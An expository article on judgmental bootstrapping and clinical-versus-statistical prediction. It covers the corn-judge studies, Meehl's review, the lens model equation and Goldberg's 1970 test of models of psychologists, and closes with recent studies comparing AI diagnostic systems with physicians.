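# Judgmental bootstrapping and statistical models of expert judges

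## Two kinds of formula: one fitted to outcomes, one fitted to a judge

In judgmental bootstrapping, a researcher fits a statistical formula to an expert's judgments and then uses the formula to make predictions in the expert's place. The expert might be a physician rating how ill patients are, or a loan officer guessing which firms will go bankrupt. Since the 1960s psychologists have often found that such a formula predicts outcomes slightly better than the expert does, even though it was fitted without any outcome data. Formulas fitted to recorded outcomes usually do better still. The studies of formulas fitted to people's judgments have a new use now that engineers train AI systems on human ratings.

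### The corn judges

In an early case from the 1910s, American experts rated ears of corn in the spring to forecast the eventual crop. *Contributions of Corn Yield Tests* records that a Professor Holden, writing for the Iowa Corn Growers Association in 1910, defined the best ear as the one that would bring the greatest profit when planted.

Hughes (1917) asked experts to rate 500 ears of corn. Armstrong (2001) reports in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* that the experts largely agreed with one another. A formula built to reproduce a typical expert's ratings matched those ratings closely but matched the actual yield poorly. The formula's weights suggest that this was partly because the experts gave too much importance to the length of the ear.

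Henry A. Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, drew on Hughes's ratings in a 1923 article. He already had grounds for doubting the experts. Murray and Beneke recount that as a young man he had tested specially selected seed corn against ordinary ears and found no difference in yield. It is unclear whether Hughes or Wallace deserves credit for the formula. Armstrong credits Hughes, while Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, credits Wallace with the idea of using a linear model to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind."

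Measurements of the ears support the complaint about length. Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, found that length, weight, number of kernel rows and several other traits correlated too weakly with yield to be useful in judging seed corn. Only ear circumference was significantly related to yield. They concluded that neither a show judge nor a farmer could pick out high-yielding ears by looking at them.

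*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) sets out the terms psychologists later settled on for studies like this one. The judge is the person making the judgments. A cue is a piece of information about a case, such as the length of an ear. The criterion is what the judge is trying to match, here the yield.

Hughes did not report how well the experts' own ratings predicted corn yield, so we cannot tell whether the formula did better or worse than the experts. The example does show that a formula can copy a judge well and still forecast badly.

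### Fitting a formula to a person

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, describes the standard procedure. A judge looks at a set of cases, each described by the same cues in numerical form, and gives every case a number. The researcher then runs a linear regression on those numbers. That means finding the constant w₀ and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on for which

Y′ = w₀ + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₖXₖ

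comes closest to the judge's answers. The Xs are the cues, and "closest" means that the squared differences between Y′ and the answers have the smallest possible sum. Each weight is the number of points by which the predicted judgment rises when that cue goes up by one unit and the others stay put.

The psychologist Paul Hoffman called formulas fitted to a judge "paramorphic" in 1960 because they reproduce the judge's answers, whatever the mental process behind them. A close fit therefore does not mean that the judge does sums in the head.

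The usual score for a judge or a formula is its validity, the correlation between its answers and the criterion. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. In *Guessing means*, a University of Pennsylvania teaching exercise, a judge answers 69, 79, 80, 85 and 87 on five cases where the correct answers are 71, 77, 79, 83 and 89, which gives a validity of 0.956. The formula that best fits the judge's answers is 1.96 times the first cue, plus 6 times the second, plus 55.3. Its outputs correlate almost perfectly with the correct answers, although it was not fitted to them.

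Five cases are too few to trust, because a regression with many cues and few cases will fit accidents of the sample, and its weights will then fail on new cases. Goldberg therefore built models on some of his cases and compared judge and model on the rest, a check called cross-validation. As a rough guide, Armstrong suggests at least 20 cases if the researcher invents them and can keep the cues uncorrelated, and more than 100 if they come from real files.

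### Same cues, different target

Suppose Hughes had fitted the equation to the recorded yields instead of the experts' ratings. The cues and the arithmetic would stay the same, but the weights would show how each cue relates to yield. A formula fitted to recorded outcomes is an actuarial model, and one fitted to a judge's answers is a model of the judge. Judgmental bootstrapping means replacing the judge with that model. Dawes calls actuarial models "proper" because their weights are the best available for predicting the outcome, and models of judges "improper" because their weights are chosen some other way.

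Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, which Dawes describes, shows how much the two can differ. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded nine cues, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with survival times. The correlations were practically zero, and some were in the wrong direction. But the cues the doctors had coded did predict survival when weighted by regression.

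A model of these doctors would not have helped. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, put the difference in validity between the doctors' models and the doctors at −0.01. The doctors could see the right things but could not combine them correctly, and a model that copied how they combined them reproduced the error.

The main reason to model the judge is that judgments are available but outcome data are not. Goldberg's example is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates from telephone interviews how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The centre learns what happened to callers only now and then, too patchily to fit a formula to the outcomes. Dawes gives the example of an admissions committee that might want to predict "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define well and nobody could measure until some 20 years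 after the students finish. Where good outcome data exist, Armstrong advises using them.

Later reviews often conflate the two. Kaufmann and Wittmann call Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* the first systematic review of the success of bootstrapping, and Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea of models of judges to the same book. But by Dawes's account, the formulas in Meehl's review were proper ones, meaning they were fitted to outcomes. Kaufmann and Wittmann do draw the distinction a few paragraphs later, when they separate "ecological" models, based on the past relation between cues and outcomes, from models that include the judge's own strategy.

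An actuarial model may beat a physician because it draws on thousands of outcomes the physician never saw. That explanation doesn't apply to a model fitted to the physician's own judgments, so the more surprising claim that such a model also beats the physician needs its own evidence. Goldberg worked out when this claim should hold from the lens model equation, an identity that splits a judge's validity into separate components.

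### The name

According to Armstrong, researchers in several fields discovered the method independently in the 1960s and did not know of one another until Dawes reviewed their work in 1971. Dawes also coined the term "bootstrapping", after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. Two older terms, "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis", are still used. The Brunswik Society (2022) traces them to work connected with Lackland Air Force Base in the early 1960s. Raymond Christal and Robert Bottenberg used "policy capturing". James Naylor and Robert Wherry, who did contract work for the base, used the acronym JAN in 1965 for a technique that grouped judges with similar policies, meaning similar sets of weights.

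Statisticians use "bootstrapping" in an unrelated sense, to mean drawing many new samples at random from one data set to find out how much an estimate would vary. Armstrong thinks the shared name is unfortunate, which is why the longer phrase "judgmental bootstrapping" exists.

### What a quick judgment is made of

Goldberg's explanation of how a model of a judge can outperform the judge starts with the observation that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction interfere, so the same person shown the same file twice will not always give the same answer. This random variation, or noise, carries no information about the case and can only lower the judge's accuracy. A formula removes it because it always gives the same answer to the same cues.

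Bias is error that recurs in the same direction for the same kind of case. The corn judges' fondness for long ears is one example. Armstrong reports another from a 1984 study by Werner and colleagues, in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 mental patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated 0.49 with how suspicious the patients seemed, but actual assaults correlated −0.03 with it. Repeating the judgments does not remove this kind of error. Bias also varies somewhat between judges. A severe examiner and a lenient one will disagree about the same essay, but each examiner's severity is habitual, so it counts as that examiner's bias and not as noise.

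Both definitions refer to error, which has to be measured against some standard. One possible standard is the outcome. Another is the person's own considered judgment, the one he or she would give with enough time, information and reflection. John Rawls gave a more demanding definition for ethics in "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951). For Rawls, a considered moral judgment comes from someone who has nothing to gain by it, has inquired carefully into the facts and feels certain of the answer. It must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places tend to judge similar cases the same way. The looser definition is enough for a diagnosis or an exam mark. Even then, a considered judgment is partly hypothetical, so researchers can only approximate it, for instance by having people take a slow second look or argue a case through with colleagues.

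With that standard in place, a quick judgment q of a case with cues x splits into three parts:

q = c(x) + b(x) + e

Here c(x) is the considered judgment, b(x) is the shift that recurs whenever this person judges such a case quickly, and e is noise, which averages to zero over repeated judgments of the same case.

Suppose that a researcher collects a great many quick judgments and looks for the formula f(x) with the smallest average squared error in reproducing them. For cases with cues x, that average is

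(c(x) + b(x) − f(x))² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The cross term drops out because the noise averages zero. No choice of f has any effect on σ², and the first term vanishes when f(x) equals c(x) + b(x). Given enough judgments and a flexible enough formula, then, the fit converges on the considered judgment plus the shift. More quick judgments will not remove the shift, because nothing in them distinguishes a recurring mistake from a sincere opinion. (A linear formula is not fully flexible. It converges on the weighted sum nearest to c(x) + b(x), and loses whatever a weighted sum cannot express, whether insight or mistake.)

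Suppose a teacher marks essays in a hurry, giving long essays 0.8 points more and short ones 0.8 points less than she would after careful rereading. Her marks also scatter from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The squared errors add, so the typical (root-mean-square) error of a quick mark is √(0.8² + 1.5²) = √2.89 = 1.7 points. A formula fitted to thousands of these quick marks removes the scatter and leaves an error of 0.8, less than half as large, without the teacher having to reread any essays.

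The gain depends on how much of the error is shift and how much is noise. With a shift of 1.5 and noise of 0.8, the quick marks would still be 1.7 points off, but the formula would only bring that down to 1.5. The total error alone therefore doesn't show whether a model of the judge is worth building. Consistency can even do harm. Armstrong mentions experiments in which academic reviewers showed a bias against surprising new findings. A reviewer with that bias and no noise would reject such findings every time, and Armstrong remarks that researchers who have them should hope for unreliable reviewers.

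### Two ways to succeed

A model of a judge can succeed by predicting the outcome or by matching what the judge would have concluded on reflection, and a model that does one may not do the other. For example, a corn judge might still overrate long ears after spending an hour on each one. A formula could then reproduce that judge's considered opinion perfectly and still forecast the harvest badly.

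The classic studies measured the first kind of success by scoring judges and models against first-year grades, bankruptcies or hospital diagnoses, generally using correlation. Correlation also cannot reveal a uniform shift in b(x), because it does not change if every judgment is too high by the same amount.

A few of the studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann collected are closer to the second kind, because their criterion was a person's judgment. In one, 13 physicians rated the severity of congestive heart failure, and the researchers scored them against one other physician. The models' validity was 0.08 higher than the physicians'. In another, 40 general practitioners decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, with a guideline expert as the standard, and the models' validity was 0.05 lower than the practitioners'. These studies measured agreement with another doctor, not with the judge's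 own more careful judgment. Testing for agreement with oneself requires comparing quick and careful judgments of the same cases, and researchers have measured roughly this kind of gap in the grading of eye disease. Moral judgments have no later outcome to check against, so agreement with one's own careful judgment is the only kind of success available.

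## Professional judgment against actuarial formulas since 1954

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered the studies in which professionals and a formula predicted the same thing, such as a student's grades or a parolee's return to crime. The professionals used clinical judgment, by which Meehl meant combining the information in their heads, whatever their profession. Most of the formulas were actuarial models, so the book did not test models of judges, but it made the accuracy of actuarial models the standard that models of judges have to meet wherever outcome data exist.

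Between 16 and 20 studies qualified, depending on how strict the selection criteria were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better, and later accounts drop the exception.

In one of the studies, from 1943, Theodore Sarbin predicted the grades of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota. His formula used only high school rank and the score on a college aptitude test. The counsellors had both numbers plus further tests, a personal history form and an interview, but their predictions were no more accurate than the formula's. For men, the formula's predictions correlated 0.45 with actual grades and the counsellors' 0.35. For women, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.69.

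Phyllis Wittman's 1941 study of 343 schizophrenic patients who received shock treatment found a wider gap between a scale and professional judgment. The 30-item scale correctly identified about nine in ten of the patients who went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatric staff identified about half. Yet many of the items were vague impressions of the kind the staff formed in their daily work.

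### Collecting information and combining it

Wittman's items illustrate a distinction Meehl insisted on, between gathering information about a case, whether by test, by interview or by watching a patient on the ward, and combining that information into a prediction. An interviewer's impression can go into a formula once the interviewer records it as a number, and a psychologist can make a prediction from test scores without calculating anything. Meehl's verdict concerned only how the information is combined, so people may still be very good at noticing things, as the doctors in Einhorn's Hodgkin's disease study were.

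In *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical* (1966), Jack Sawyer sorted 45 studies by how the data were collected and how they were combined into predictions. Formulas did at least as well as people at combining the data, however it was collected. The best results came from giving a formula both test scores and human observations.

Dawes, David Faust and Meehl set out the conditions for a fair comparison in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). The clinician's and the formula's predictions must be based on the same data about each case, but their earlier training can differ. For example, the clinician may have twenty years of practice, while the formula may be derived from a few hundred old files. The researcher must also cross-validate the formula on new cases.

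Leli and Filskov compared a statistical rule with clinicians in detecting progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. The rule, derived from one set of patients, classified 83% of a new set correctly. Inexperienced clinicians working from the same test results got 63% right, and experienced ones 58%.

Sarbin's study does not meet the same-data condition, because the counsellors had more information than the formula used. When professionals have this advantage, a win for the formula is more convincing, but a win for the professionals is hard to interpret because the extra information alone may explain it.

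### How often the formula wins, and by how much

The standard count comes from *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, 2000), which compared professional judgment with formulas across 136 studies of human health and behaviour. An earlier summary by Grove and Meehl found the formula more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians more accurate in 8, and the two roughly equal in 64. In the 2000 article, the formula was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and they kept an advantage regardless of the clinicians' experience or the type of judgment.

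In a 1996 preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5 percent of the 136 studies favoured the clinicians. This is slightly too low, since 8 of 136 is about 6 percent. Grove and Meehl attributed the eight exceptions to chance and to the extra information that clinicians had in some of them. Neither explanation is unreasonable, but an advocate of clinical judgment could fairly offer similar explanations for some of the 64 studies that favoured the formulas.

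Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) limited *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* to mental health practitioners and found 67 studies spanning 56 years. They took 48 comparisons from the most rigorous of these. The formula was clearly more accurate in about half, the practitioners were in about a tenth, and the two were close in the rest. They translate the average effect size of 0.12 into a 13% increase in accuracy from using the formula, though psychologists usually call an effect of that size small. The formula's advantage varied with the kind of prediction and with how much information the formula and the practitioners each had.

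Hiring and university admissions show a larger gap. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, compared experts' judgments based on applicants' scores with formulas' predictions from such scores. For job performance, the formulas' average validity was 0.44 and the experts' was 0.28. Squaring these correlations shows that the formulas accounted for 19% of the variation in performance and the experts for 8%. For university grades the gap was narrower, 0.58 against 0.48. The formulas predicted better even though the experts often knew the job and the organisation well. This review rests on far fewer studies than the one by Grove and colleagues, so the exact size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

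Overall, formulas usually predict slightly better than professionals or about as well. Even when the two are equally accurate, the formula has an advantage because it costs almost nothing to run once built.

These reviews cannot establish why the formula is more accurate than professional judgment. An actuarial model is free of noise and has better-founded weights, and either could account for the gain. A model of the judge has only the first advantage, so it can help separate the two explanations.

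A more recent dispute shows that the outcome of such comparisons depends heavily on how they are set up. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* and got the same result when participants learned after every guess whether they had been right. Judges and parole officers do not get this kind of feedback. When the researchers removed it, or gave both the participants and the formulas more information about each defendant, the formulas predicted better than the participants.

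### Broken legs

Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but his friend knows that he has just broken his leg. The friend should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs. The example is Meehl's, and such a rare, decisive fact is now called a broken-leg cue.

Meehl accepted the logic but denied that clinicians are often in the friend's position. A broken leg is easy for anyone to verify and all but rules out the outing, whereas a feeling that a patient is holding something back is harder to verify and supports much weaker conclusions.

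Overruling a formula that answers yes or no improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the overruled cases. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 cases and a clinician overrules it in 20. If 40% of the answers she overrules are wrong, she is finding errors at twice the formula's overall error rate. Yet she corrects 8 errors and creates 12 new ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 76%.

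Clinicians often seem to override statistical rules when they shouldn't. Leli and Filskov also gave their clinicians the rule's answers. The inexperienced group rose to 68% and the experienced group to 75%, but both would have reached 83% by copying the rule. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians left to themselves find too many exceptions. The statistician Cosma Shalizi similarly suggests in his notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) that experts who see the statistical result give it too little weight and their own opinion too much.

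The pattern found with regression formulas also holds for AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people alone outperformed the AI, and to reduce it when the AI alone outperformed people.

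A broken leg can still justify overruling the formula, but only facts that are both verifiable and close to decisive should count as broken legs. If a researcher fits a model of the judge to files that don't record broken legs, the model will also miss every one, even those the judge would have noticed immediately.

### What the experts were not shown

Another complaint is that the comparisons favor the formula. A doctor normally sees and talks to the patient, but many experiments provided only a sheet of numbers. Shalizi takes this complaint seriously and points to a rival line of research, associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in which people often judge well using simple rules of thumb on problems presented in their natural form. He would like to see ordinary clinical judgment compared with a statistical model on a representative sample of real cases.

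Some of the evidence already comes from professionals who met the people they assessed, as Sarbin's counsellors did with their students. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the information included a clinical interview.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) open *Statistical Prediction Versus Clinical Prediction* with a starker example from Pennsylvania, where offenders serving longer sentences come up for parole after half the maximum term. An interviewer, who could read each prisoner's file, met him and rated the risk of releasing him. Those ratings correlated about 0.06 with later failure on parole, while a formula using the type of offence and the numbers of past convictions and prison rule violations reached about 0.22. The formula predicted weakly, but the interviewers' ratings had almost no predictive value.

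The complaint therefore fails as a general defence of clinical judgment, but it has more force against the many experiments in which clinicians could not ask follow-up questions. A practising doctor who sees an odd result orders another test. That skill cannot affect the result when clinicians and formulas are compared on fixed case files, and neither Meehl's review nor its successors could measure it.

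### What counts as the right answer

Comparing professionals with formulas requires a measure of the outcome, and many of the measures used are poor. Studies use supervisors' ratings as a proxy for good work and first-year grades as a proxy for a good education. A professional who was aiming at something broader may do worse than the formula on these narrow measures without having judged badly.

A bad criterion can also favour the professionals. In Wittman's study, the staff's predictions had probably influenced the ratings of patients' outcomes, which would have made the staff look more accurate than they were, but the formula still outperformed them.

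Benjamin Recht (2025) makes a deeper version of the complaint in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. He argues that once someone has fixed the outcome in advance, turned each case into numbers and chosen to measure average performance, a rule optimized for averages should beat professional judgment. This seems right, and it makes Meehl's result less surprising but no less useful. Those conditions fit an admissions office that wants high average grades, but not a doctor who must decide with a patient which risks are worth taking.

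A related problem arises when the decision changes the outcome. Shalizi endorses an argument by the legal scholar Sonja Starr about risk scores in sentencing. The court needs to know how a longer or shorter sentence would change the risk that a defendant reoffends. A formula that predicts who will reoffend under current conditions does not estimate that effect, however accurate its predictions are.

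### Formulas that travel badly

A formula's weights that suit one hospital may not suit another, because the patients differ, staff record things differently, and the outcome may be rarer. Testing the formula on new cases from the original hospital will not reveal these problems.

Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the figure at Michigan was 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all stays.

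Shalizi cites "Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine", an essay by the emergency physician Justin Morgenstern, and remarks that if Morgenstern is right, the rules discussed in the essay are useless and possibly harmful. Shalizi adds that a rule that doesn't help a good clinician might still help a bad one.

The Michigan result shows that a formula can't be assumed to beat the staff, so the practical answer is to test it where it will be used and to keep testing it. People also carry habits from one hospital to another, and nobody routinely measures how well those habits work in the new hospital, which is a reason to measure them as well as the formula.

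### A machine that asks its own questions

In almost all of this research, a person or a file supplied the facts and the formula only combined them. MAI-DxO, a system that itself selects which facts to gather, is an exception. Microsoft published a test of the system in *Science* in October 2026, and Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the study.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An AI system or a physician starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and may then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A second AI model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. A third compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it out of five, and a score of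 four or more counts as correct.

In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays the roles of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks tests that would distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. These gaps are much larger than any in the older reviews.

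The results also depend on the conditions under which the doctors worked. Access to reference material alone raised their scores on the hard cases by 14 percentage points. Each physician worked alone, and the study did not include the specialist teams that a real patient with a baffling illness would probably end up seeing.

*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, gives an example of what the freedom to investigate can add. A patient had been falling repeatedly, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. An ordinary GPT-5 model investigated nerve disorders with a string of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with a past gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, suspected scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. This is close to a broken-leg cue, and here a machine followed it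 up. Meehl's formulas could not have done this, because they used a list of cues fixed beforehand.

The difference in design makes the result harder to interpret in Meehl's terms. The study deliberately drops the same-data condition, since each side asks its own questions and they therefore diagnose from different facts. A high score may come from better questions, better reasoning about the answers, or both. The system is also hard to place among the older kinds of formula. Nobody fitted a short list of weights to these patients' outcomes, and a language model learns largely from text written by people, including a great deal by doctors.

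A study from the spring of 2026 was closer to the old format. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that researchers gave an OpenAI model the profiles and histories of emergency patients. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. It worked from text alone, and Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that clinicians treating a real patient must also attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues. The model led by 12 points, compared with 33 on Microsoft's emergency cases. The two studies differed in their patients, models and doctors as well as in the questioning, so the questioning may not explain the smaller lead.

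In Microsoft's simulation, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result when someone orders a test that the original case never mentions. The designers first had it answer "Not Available", but that revealed which lines of inquiry were dead ends. The Gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis, so an invented result might hint at it. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of its replies, both real and invented. The physicians flagged eight but decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

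A crossed experiment could separate the effect of questioning from the effect of reasoning. Physicians and the machine would each diagnose from the facts they had collected and from the facts the other had collected, and researchers would compare all four combinations. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft's next step is a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will deal with MAI-DxO directly while physicians evaluate them independently. That will replace the simulated patients with real ones, but if each side again gathers its own facts, a win for the machine could still come from either better questioning or better reasoning.

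## Twenty-nine psychologists and 861 patients: Goldberg's test of 1970

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, tested whether a model of a clinician could be more accurate than the clinician through consistency alone, without weights drawn from outcomes. For most of the 29 psychologists in his data, the model was more accurate by a small margin. Averaging the psychologists' judgments worked better than modelling a typical one of them, though this result from the same article is less often quoted.

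### Forerunners

Goldberg called his ideas "hardly novel". In *Man-Computer Cooperation in Decisions Requiring Common Sense*, Yntema and Torgerson (1961) had proposed that people tell computers how they want decisions made and let the computers make them. They suspected that judgments worked out in advance from a person's rules would sometimes be better than those the person made case by case.

In their experiment, as Goldberg recounts it, people learned to judge objects that varied in size, shape and colour. They went through the 180 combinations repeatedly, with feedback on the right answers. Those answers depended on how the cues combined, so no weighted sum could reproduce them exactly. By the end of training, one learner's judgments correlated 0.84 with the right answers, and a linear model of those judgments correlated 0.89. The model had the wrong form for the task and probably lost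 some of what the learner knew, but it also removed the learner's slips, which evidently reduced accuracy more. Goldberg found this "extremely compelling", although his figures are for a single learner.

The technique of describing a judge with a regression formula owes much to Hoffman's *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. A formula for a judge is incomplete in the same way. If X + Y predicts a judge's answers well, so does the square root of X² + 2XY + Y², because the two are equal whenever the sum is positive. The fit cannot show which calculation the judge performs, if either.

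Judges' own accounts of how they think can't be relied on either. Hoffman describes a counselling psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scales and explained how the scales worked in pairs and how extreme scores counted for more. A formula built to that description correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the eight scales correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

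Dudycha and Naylor, whom Goldberg quotes, wrote in 1966 that people tend to find the right strategy but fail to apply it consistently, so the strategy should replace the person. By the mid-1960s, Cronbach and Gleser had also discussed a similar scheme for assigning personnel. They warned that if the judges share a misconception about some piece of information, the formula will weight it wrongly too.

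### The profiles and the psychologists

Goldberg used test profiles that Meehl had gathered in the 1950s from 861 psychiatric patients at seven American hospitals and clinics. Each profile was a patient's set of scores on the scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire. The clinics had diagnosed each patient as either psychotic, which meant severely ill with a disorder such as schizophrenia, or neurotic, an older label for milder conditions such as chronic anxiety. About 47% were diagnosed as psychotic.

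Each profile consisted of 11 scores. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, sorts them into three groups. Four scales are associated with neurosis: hypochondriasis, depression, hysteria and psychasthenia (roughly, obsessive worry). Five are associated with psychosis, at least among these patients: paranoia, schizophrenia, hypomania, psychopathic deviation and eccentric thoughts. The remaining two measure defensiveness in answering the test.

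Meehl had chosen a problem that ought to suit human experts. Clinicians who used the MMPI believed that the pattern of the whole profile separated psychotics from neurotics, and that adding up single scales would therefore work badly. Later research did not support this belief, but Goldberg points out that the psychologists in the study held it. That makes the task a reasonable stand-in for others where experts think they are reading complicated patterns.

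Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, with varying amounts of training and experience, rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Their ratings within each hospital's set had to follow a fixed bell-shaped distribution. Goldberg scored each psychologist by the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses, which were coded 0 or 1. He then regressed each psychologist's ratings on the profiles' 11 scale scores and used the weights as that psychologist's model.

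### The lens model equation

To work out when the model should win, Goldberg used an equation that Kenneth Hammond and two colleagues published in 1964 and Tucker simplified the same year. Its name comes from Hammond's teacher Egon Brunswik, who pictured a person perceiving the world through a "lens" of imperfect cues. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, credit Hammond with introducing the equation to the study of judgment. It has five terms:

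- r_a is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- R_e is the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the cues for predicting it. It measures how predictable the outcome is.
- R_s is the correlation between the judgments and the best weighted sum of the cues for predicting them. It measures how well a linear model reproduces the judge.
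- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge's weights lead to much the same predictions as the right ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge knows something valid that a weighted sum of the listed cues cannot express.

The equation is

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The derivation starts by scaling the judgments and the criterion to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Regression then splits each into a predicted part and a leftover. The predicted part of the criterion has a standard deviation of R_e, and since the variances of the two parts add up to 1, the leftover has a standard deviation of √(1 − R_e²). The judgments split in the same way, with R_s in place of R_e.

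The correlation between judgments and criterion is now the average of their product across cases. Multiplying out gives four terms, two of which average zero because the leftovers from a least-squares regression are uncorrelated with every cue, and so with any weighted sum of the cues. The predicted parts contribute their correlation times their standard deviations, G·R_e·R_s, and the leftovers likewise contribute C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²). The equation requires no assumption about how the judge thinks, and it holds exactly for the cases used in the two regressions.

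Now put the model in the judge's place. The model's answers are a weighted sum with no leftover, so R_s becomes 1 and the C term disappears. The model's validity is therefore

r_m = G·R_e

and its advantage over the judge is

r_m − r_a = G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The model's validity rises because it applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency, but falls to the extent that the weights leave out valid knowledge. If a weighted sum predicted the criterion perfectly, R_e would be 1, nothing valid would be left out, and the model of any judge with positive validity and an R_s below 1 would predict better than the judge. If a weighted sum reproduced the judge's predictions perfectly, the model and the judge would be equally accurate.

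Goldberg's averages across the 29 psychologists were G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The model's validity is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. For the psychologist, the linear part contributes 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24 and the rest contributes 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05, for a total of 0.29. The actual average was 0.28, and the two differ because multiplying averages is not quite the same as averaging products. The formula for the advantage gives the model a gain of 0.072 and a loss of 0.046, for a net 0.026, close to the observed 0.028.

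The psychologists' unmodelled knowledge therefore had some predictive value. With these averages, C would have had to be about 0.13 for the typical psychologist to match the model's accuracy.

### Man against model

Over all 861 profiles, 25 of the 29 models (86%) had higher validity than the psychologists they were modeled on. Three of the other four matched their psychologists to two decimal places, and the last was 0.01 lower. The largest gains were 0.07.

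Those figures come from models fitted and tested on the same profiles. Goldberg also cross-validated the models, using smaller and smaller samples of the profiles and rotating them so that he fitted models to each part in turn. Models fitted on half the profiles still outperformed the psychologists in 86% of comparisons, and those fitted on a seventh did so in 79%. Models fitted on a tenth, which left about 86 profiles to estimate 11 weights, did so in 72%, and the average advantage fell only from 0.03 to 0.02.

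The psychologists did best on the 200 profiles from one of the seven sources, where their average validity was 0.43. All 29 models outperformed their psychologists on those profiles. When Goldberg fitted the models to only 33 profiles, which is very few for 11 weights, 62% of the models still outperformed their psychologists.

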